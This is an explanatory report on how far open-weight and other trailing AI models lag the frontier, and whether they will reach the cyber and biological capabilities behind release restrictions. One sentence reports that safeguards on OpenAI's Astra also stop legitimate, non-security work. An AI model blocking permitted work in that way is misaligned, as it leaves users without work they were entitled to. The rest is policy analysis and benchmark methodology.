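# Whether AI models behind the frontier will have the dangerous capabilities that lead developers to restrict release

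## What it means to be one or two generations behind

Since 2025, AI developers have restricted the release of several of their best models because people could use them to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A developer can withhold a model, limit access to vetted users, or add extra safeguards before selling it. Most restrictions so far come from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers keep publishing models that score somewhat lower. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. If models a little behind the best soon acquire the same dangerous abilities, restricting the best one only delays wider access to those abilities. The length of that delay depends partly on what "behind" means.

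### Rank and threshold

The frontier is the best score any released model has reached on a given measure by a given date. A trailing model is one that scores below the frontier when it comes out, whoever made it. Both terms describe rank, so they shift whenever a better model appears. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a fixed level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires a restriction.

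OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. This definition is based on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them (code or input that uses a software flaw to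 do something unauthorised) without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

None of these definitions refers to how a model compares with other models, so one ranked twentieth in the world could still meet them.

In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave it first to a small number of approved customers because it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. OpenAI rated it Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, has a High rating. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber on the same day to every customer of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised penetration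 testing and exploit development. GPT-5.6 Cyber was now a generation behind, but its capabilities had not changed. More customers could use it, though the general public still could not.

A model's rank does matter in one respect, because defenders who get a better model first can fix some of the software flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. For this reason, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave large software companies early use of a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, before similar abilities spread. A threshold that refers to "hardened" targets will therefore become somewhat harder to meet as the targets improve. But a head start only helps if people install the fixes, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from a policy institute, warns that many systems go unpatched for months or even years.

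The useful questions about a trailing model are when it crosses a threshold, how much it costs to use at that level, and which safeguards come with it. Cost matters because fewer people can afford an expensive model. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) after participants used up their free credits. A trailing model with the same ability at a small fraction of that price would pose a different problem, even if it arrived a year later.

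### Whose model is behind

"A generation behind" can refer to a developer's own older model, a smaller version of its best model, or another developer's model, and the risks of these differ considerably.

An older model may have been at the frontier when it was released, so it is "trailing" only in a loose sense. Its developer has usually tested it at length and still controls access to it. OpenAI has used an older model as a safe fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, that send high-risk requests to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2.

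A developer's smaller model comes out around the same time as its best model and costs less to run. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards and, at the same time, Claude Sonnet 4 without them. The same company tested both models and could revisit the decision later.

A company that restricts its own model can't control who uses a rival's. If the rival's model is closed, its developer can at least check who is asking for what. Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close in British government tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Defenders had less time to prepare, but OpenAI kept strict guardrails on the public version and offered a more permissive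 one only to vetted defenders.

An open-weight model from another developer matters most for misuse, because most of the protections around a closed model are part of the service and are not included in downloadable weights. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists classifiers that monitor conversations, tighter limits on accounts it considers risky, and a team that responds around the clock to newly found ways past the safeguards. A developer can't apply these measures to a copy running on someone else's computer. Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into an open-weight model. Once the weights are published, the developer can't recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce.

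Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls around its model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, because a thief could use the model without any of the protections on the service. An open-weight release deliberately gives everyone that same access. This is harmless for a weak model, and most open-weight models are weak. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others in July 2025. The worry is about the few most capable models. Özcan and colleagues wrote that no common standard existed for these, so one company could publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release that way. They had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by then, but they did not treat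 its absence as evidence of safety.

### Generations and months

Model generations vary too much in length to be a good unit of time. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about ten months, through five releases (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5). IAPS estimated that Chinese models were roughly seven months behind American ones in spring 2026, and how many generations that is depends on which developer's version numbers one uses.

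| Product line | Period | Average step | Seven months, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 29 months | about a quarter |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 13 months | about half |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.5 | November 2025 to September 2026 | 2 months | three to four |

The steps between models also differ in size. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public test based on real flaws in web applications, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, and the two tied on professional-level hacking puzzles. Yet OpenAI treated only the newer model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported a striking leap in cyber ability between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came two months later. Models that share a generation name can also fall on different sides of a threshold. "One generation behind GPT-6" might mean GPT-5, which OpenAI did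 not treat as High in cybersecurity, or GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it did.

Measuring the lag in months avoids most of the problems with counting generations. The lag is the time between when a frontier model first reaches a given score and when a trailing model first matches it. Converting a lag into releases makes sense only for a named product line, as in "seven months, or three to four Opus releases".

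### The restrictions so far

The main restrictions since May 2025, with the ability that prompted each, are these:

- May 2025, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the first time it had done so, as set out in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The announcement came on 22 May, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the safeguards were wider than biology. They include classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content.
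- July 2025, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI treated this model, which can research on the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. The decision appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of its next flagship, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records.
- February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex. This was OpenAI's first launch with High safeguards for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The ability in question was automating attacks, or the search for exploitable flaws, on a large scale.
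- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. By October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers.
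- September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that it met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company planned a broad release with extra safeguards but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers at first. Those safeguards can also stop legitimate work, including work that has nothing to do with security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.
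- November 2026, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a tool for finding and validating exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. OpenAI says its staff used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

### Precaution and demonstrated ability

The first three entries were precautions. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. Its policy at the time required them for any model it could not yet judge to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and allowed it to apply them early. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, and it said it might loosen them for Opus 4 if further test results were favorable.

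OpenAI likewise had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models were already on the verge of the High capability threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements can move a model past it. The same must hold for trailing models, which may also cross a threshold without any one release standing out.

The case for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High was a little stronger. OpenAI had set warning scores on three cyber tests, and this was the first model to pass all of them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* calls that model very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI considered the three scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside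 evaluator Irregular, calls the rating a conservative posture and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, another cyber test.

With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic acted on what the model had already done. The company states in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its formal thresholds. A list of official threshold crossings would therefore miss one of the most consequential restrictions to date. Anthropic was much less certain about biology, where it found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it applied strong safeguards anyway.

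On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. By 1 September, less than four weeks later, expert-led tests of the model had produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it based its conclusion on what the model did, and it was reporting two of the flaws Astra had used to the software's maintainers.

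This distinction affects what it means for a trailing model to catch up. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's three tests would have reached the point where its developer could no longer rule out High ability, possibly well before it had that ability. One that matched Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting unknown flaws would have the ability. Adding the lag to the date of a precautionary restriction will therefore tend to give too early a date for real danger. The estimate can also be too late, because a model may already be over a threshold when the tests place it below. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

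## Measuring how many months behind a model is

To calculate a model's lag, an evaluator scores the model, finds the first frontier model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between their release dates. The hard part is getting a suitable score, because most benchmarks test one narrow skill and few have results for every model of the past three years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It works like marking an exam in which each student answered different questions. A statistical procedure estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, finding the values that best fit all the known results. This puts models from different years on one scale, and a high score on a hard benchmark raises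 a model's ECI more than a high score on an easy one. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Most other recent models have a margin of error of roughly two or three points either way.

### A worked calculation

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It has an ECI of 152.0 in the scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September for an analysis of the frontier. The first frontier model at or above 152.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 and came out on 18 November 2025. The lag is 210 days, or just under seven months. The same arithmetic on other open-weight models gives a wide range:

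| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First frontier model at that score | Its release | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (142.7) | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |
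| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart, and their scores differ by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Yet their lags differ by three and a half months because the frontier rises in steps. It hardly moved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so a model that scores just below GPT-5 gets a much earlier comparison date than one that scores just above it. For this reason alone, the lag measured for a single model can easily be wrong by a few months.

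The steps also explain the very short lag of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made many people think China had caught up. R1 scored three points below OpenAI's o1, but its lag is only five weeks because o1 was the first released model to beat R1's score, in December 2024. The first open-weight model to reach o1's own score was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 25 July 2025, more than seven months after o1.

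For release restrictions, the time until an open-weight model reaches the restricted model's own score is usually the more relevant figure, since the developer restricted the model for what it could do at that level. But nobody can calculate it until that happens. By mid-August 2026, over five months after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, no open-weight model in the ECI data had scored as high.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured lags in this second way in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so they chose separate tests for each of three periods and timed how long open models took to pass each period's first important closed model. An updated DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves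 with every period, but they have only three periods, and the result depends on which closed model they measure from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

### Epoch's averages

Averaging over many dates smooths out some of these jumps. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

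A second estimate from Epoch AI, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, puts the average lag at four months and the average gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

For each day in the period, the newer method takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average lag therefore includes the time spent waiting for the next open release. Based on the point scores in the table above, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on the day it came out and 6.3 months behind by 28 May, when it was still the best open-weight model.

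### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, a gap of 8 points is equivalent to just under seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), but the published lag for the same models is four months.

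Most of the difference comes from the rule for when two models count as tied. The gap in score is a simple subtraction. To allow for measurement error in the gap in time, Epoch AI draws many random resamples of the benchmark results and recalculates the index for each one. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

That rule is a reasonable test of whether the data can rule out a tie, but it can only shorten the measured lag, because it credits the open model with matching newer models than its best-estimate score would allow. Noisier benchmarks would shorten the measured lag further, even if the models' abilities stayed the same. When the institute instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The last month or so of difference is unsurprising, since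 the frontier moves in steps and 14 points a year is an average.

Six or seven months is the better estimate from these data of how long after the frontier a trailing model has probably reached a given level. Four months is closer to the shortest lag that the evidence can't rule out.

Each month of lag also now represents more points. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag meant a difference of 2 points. It now means nearly 5. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi placed that model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that the months are "denser" now, meaning that more progress happens in each one.

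### The US government's tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own evaluations of Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. The comparison used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

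To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1260. That difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks of a difficulty at which V4 Pro solves half.

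Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

The two sets of measurements agree fairly well, even though V4 Pro's eight-month lag is twice Epoch's average of four. The ECI scores also place V4 Pro just below GPT-5, at a lag of 8.5 months. Epoch's average is lower because it tracks the best open-weight model and uses a generous rule for ties, and V4 Pro wasn't the best open-weight model of its month on that index. For GLM-5.2, the ECI gives a lag of just under seven months and CAISI's comparison gives six.

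### Public and private benchmarks

Developers' own figures usually suggest a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for the same model, using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the results, including some that are not public. In its technical paper, DeepSeek conceded a gap of roughly three to six months, more than its scores suggested, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the American think tank CFR.

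Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can raise a public score without training on the answers, by building training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Their own results may show this effect. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, which would mean a lag of about five weeks, but staff at their firm still preferred Fable for daily work. On the ECI, K3 is about four months behind. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its own estimate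 of the lag may therefore be too short.

Old tests cause a related problem. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and a follower appears to have caught up. Some of CAISI's results, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
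| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 showed no lag on the mathematics tests and scored above the restricted Mythos Preview on one of them, but it scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench. Tuning to public tests and saturation both make the lag look shorter than it is. Because PortBench is both private and harder, the table can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

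News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which has the same problem. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Converting this gap into months requires knowing when a frontier model first scored 81.1. Two points can take a long time to gain near the top of a test.

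### Errors in running and dating the models

Some errors make trailing models look worse than they are. A badly configured copy of an open-weight model scores lower than the developer's own copy. Evaluators often run these models through commercial hosting companies, partly to keep private test questions away from the developer. Epoch AI's data include results for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 obtained through such hosts. A fault at the host would exaggerate the lag, especially on private tests.

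CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It then checked that it could reproduce the developer's published results on two benchmarks. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores on those tests were 5–10% lower. CAISI also switched off the service-level safeguards on the American models in its capability tests, because refusals would have lowered their scores and made the lag look shorter than it was.

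Missing results can have a similar effect to bad hosting. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few evaluations of several new open-weight models to give them an ECI, and it noted that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. Later results can also shift existing scores. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were 7.8 points apart in the May 2026 data and 10.7 points apart in the data for Epoch AI's September analysis, presumably because more benchmark results had come in. Neither model had changed, but the 2.9-point increase is equivalent to about two and a half months at the current pace.

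The leading companies are further ahead than comparisons of released models show, because they have models they haven't released yet. Cloutier and colleagues point out that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the release of Fable 5. On that assumption, a rival that matched Fable 5 on its release day would still have been almost four months behind Anthropic.

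Restricted releases make the starting date even harder to choose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, but the September ECI data have no score for it, and the first Anthropic model they list at the frontier in 2026 is Fable 5, from June. Estimates of how much time a restriction provides should count from April, when the restricted model first became available outside the company.

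### Estimates from autumn 2026

More recent estimates of the lag mostly fall between four and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, includes a September test of visual and spatial reasoning. The test used 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The institute's index for cyber skills gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

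*China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, which is close to IAPS's estimate of seven months for the spring. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a shorter estimate from Mozilla.

The longest figure is a projection in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models. The article cites the institute's six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, although that number comes from the cyber index. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,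 scored 47. The company had recently changed the index's tests, which may explain part of any apparent widening since the summer.

Together, these measurements support a general lag of about six to eight months for the best open-weight models in 2026. The shorter estimates tend to rely on public benchmarks or count near-ties as ties, and both practices make the trailing models look closer to the frontier.

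### Models on consumer hardware

The best open-weight models are free to download but hard to run. CAISI needed data-centre processors to run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models that fit on a home computer's graphics card are smaller and reach the same performance later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the frontier's performance within a year. Its list of work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate.

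Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough update. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, a common way of shrinking a model, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The model came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 142.4, slightly below the 142.7 that o1 had reached more than 15 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model of similar size from the same month, scored 145.0. The first frontier model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released almost exactly a year earlier. By this count, the better of the two small models was still about a year behind the frontier in spring 2026, when the best open-weight model of any size was five months behind at its release. Shrinking a model can reduce its performance somewhat, so the true delay on a home computer may be a little longer.

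## Why the same capability costs less to train each year

Trailing developers can match a frontier model within months, sometimes with less computation, because training a model to a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that drop. The amount of computation per dollar from machine learning processors doubles about every two years, so it grew by a factor of four over the period, while the training cost fell by a factor of 200.

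Most of the rest came from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Better model designs, training methods and data all raise it. Researchers usually express gains in efficiency as the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance, so the largest developers move further ahead too. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b is an example of the performance effect. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it took about as much training computation as GPT-3 had five years earlier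 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a hypothetical "Capability X", which appears once a model passes a fixed level of performance, and three developers with large, medium and small budgets. At first none of them can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, then the medium-sized company, and finally the individual with the small budget. By then the largest developer has gone well beyond it. If X is dangerous, the biggest spenders will usually encounter it first, and everyone else will encounter it later.

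The authors make an exception for some specialised tools, which need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3.

The leading developer's later progress doesn't stop others from reaching a given capability, and it helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

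The paper's basic model assumes that people can only use AI systems they train themselves. As the paper acknowledges, open weights remove that limit, so the developer to watch behind the frontier is the best-equipped one willing to publish its weights.

### How long a follower needs

Suppose a leader trains the first model at some level using *C* operations. If the computation needed for that level falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes *C*/*r*ᵗ. A follower starts with *C*/*k* operations, so *k* is the leader's initial advantage, and its computation grows by a factor *g* each year. It catches up when it has as much as it needs:

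(*C*/*k*) · *g*ᵗ = *C*/*r*ᵗ, which gives *t* = ln *k* / ln(*r g*).

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation and no growth (*k* = 10, *g* = 1) catches up after 25 months if the computation required falls threefold a year. If the follower's computation also grows fivefold a year, it catches up after 10 months. Even a developer with a flat budget gets some growth from cheaper chips. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, *g* is about 1.4 and the follower catches up after 19 months.

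The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap in computation, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's computation needs only twice as long to reach the same capability as one with a tenth. A follower with a ten-thousandth would need about eight years at *r* = 3, or a little over three at *r* = 16.

The formula leaves out the months needed to prepare and run the training, and it assumes that a follower learns of new methods immediately. It also has no separate term for two shortcuts, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and post-training (any training after the first large pass over text).

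### Estimates of the yearly fall

The result depends heavily on *r*, and published estimates range from about 3 to 60.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first large pass over text. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation on updated data, which gives a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

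Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They expressed a model's capability as *a* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training computation, *a* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *a*, they compared large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama, since the models in a family share a training recipe. This gave an average *a* of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The annual reduction factor is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

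The weak point is *a*, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply savings of 4- to 5-fold a year and the third implies 20-fold, a difference the authors could not explain. Their full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. They measure something slightly different, which is how quickly the least computation needed to match a score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the author drew a line through the models that set new records for low training computation between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which scores were most informative gave about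 60-fold.

The full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, checks this against two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training computation, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training.

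Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought the MIRI figures were too high because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use less computation in training and more when they run. He also suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. Without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He agreed that 3 was too low for catching up.

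The two then made forecasts for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025. Shah expected that matching its score a year later would take about 13 times less computation, and the MIRI author expected 20 times less. Their forecasts were much closer than one would expect from their argument.

Single comparisons can still give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall 240-million-fold. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Several well-known estimates cluster around 3 or 4, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some of them describe the cost of training a model and another describes the cost of running one.

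The formula should use the catch-up rate, because a follower is aiming at a level that someone has already reached and can learn from the model that reached it. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out distilled models, which makes sense for studying how methods improve but excludes one of the main ways followers save computation. The Epoch AI article puts the overall rate at about a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would take anywhere from 7 months to more than three years to catch up.

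| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall (*r*) | Months to catch up from a tenth of the computation | Initial advantage (*k*) overcome in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 12 | 5 |
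| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 7 | 15 |

The last two columns assume that the follower's computation does not grow.

### Why observed lags are shorter

The best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to eight months. If the gap in computation is tenfold, only the highest estimate of *r* gives a delay in that range. The well-known estimate of 3 gives a delay of two years.

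One possible explanation is that the gap in computation is smaller than tenfold. At *r* = 3, a follower could close an eight-month lag if it started with about half the leader's computation. Developers rarely publish computation figures for recent closed models, so the size of the gap is hard to check. Followers may also be adding computation quickly. With *r* = 6 and fivefold annual growth in computation, a tenfold gap closes in eight months. Or followers may be using distillation and post-training to save more computation than the lower estimates allow for. All three explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the lag alone how much each contributes.

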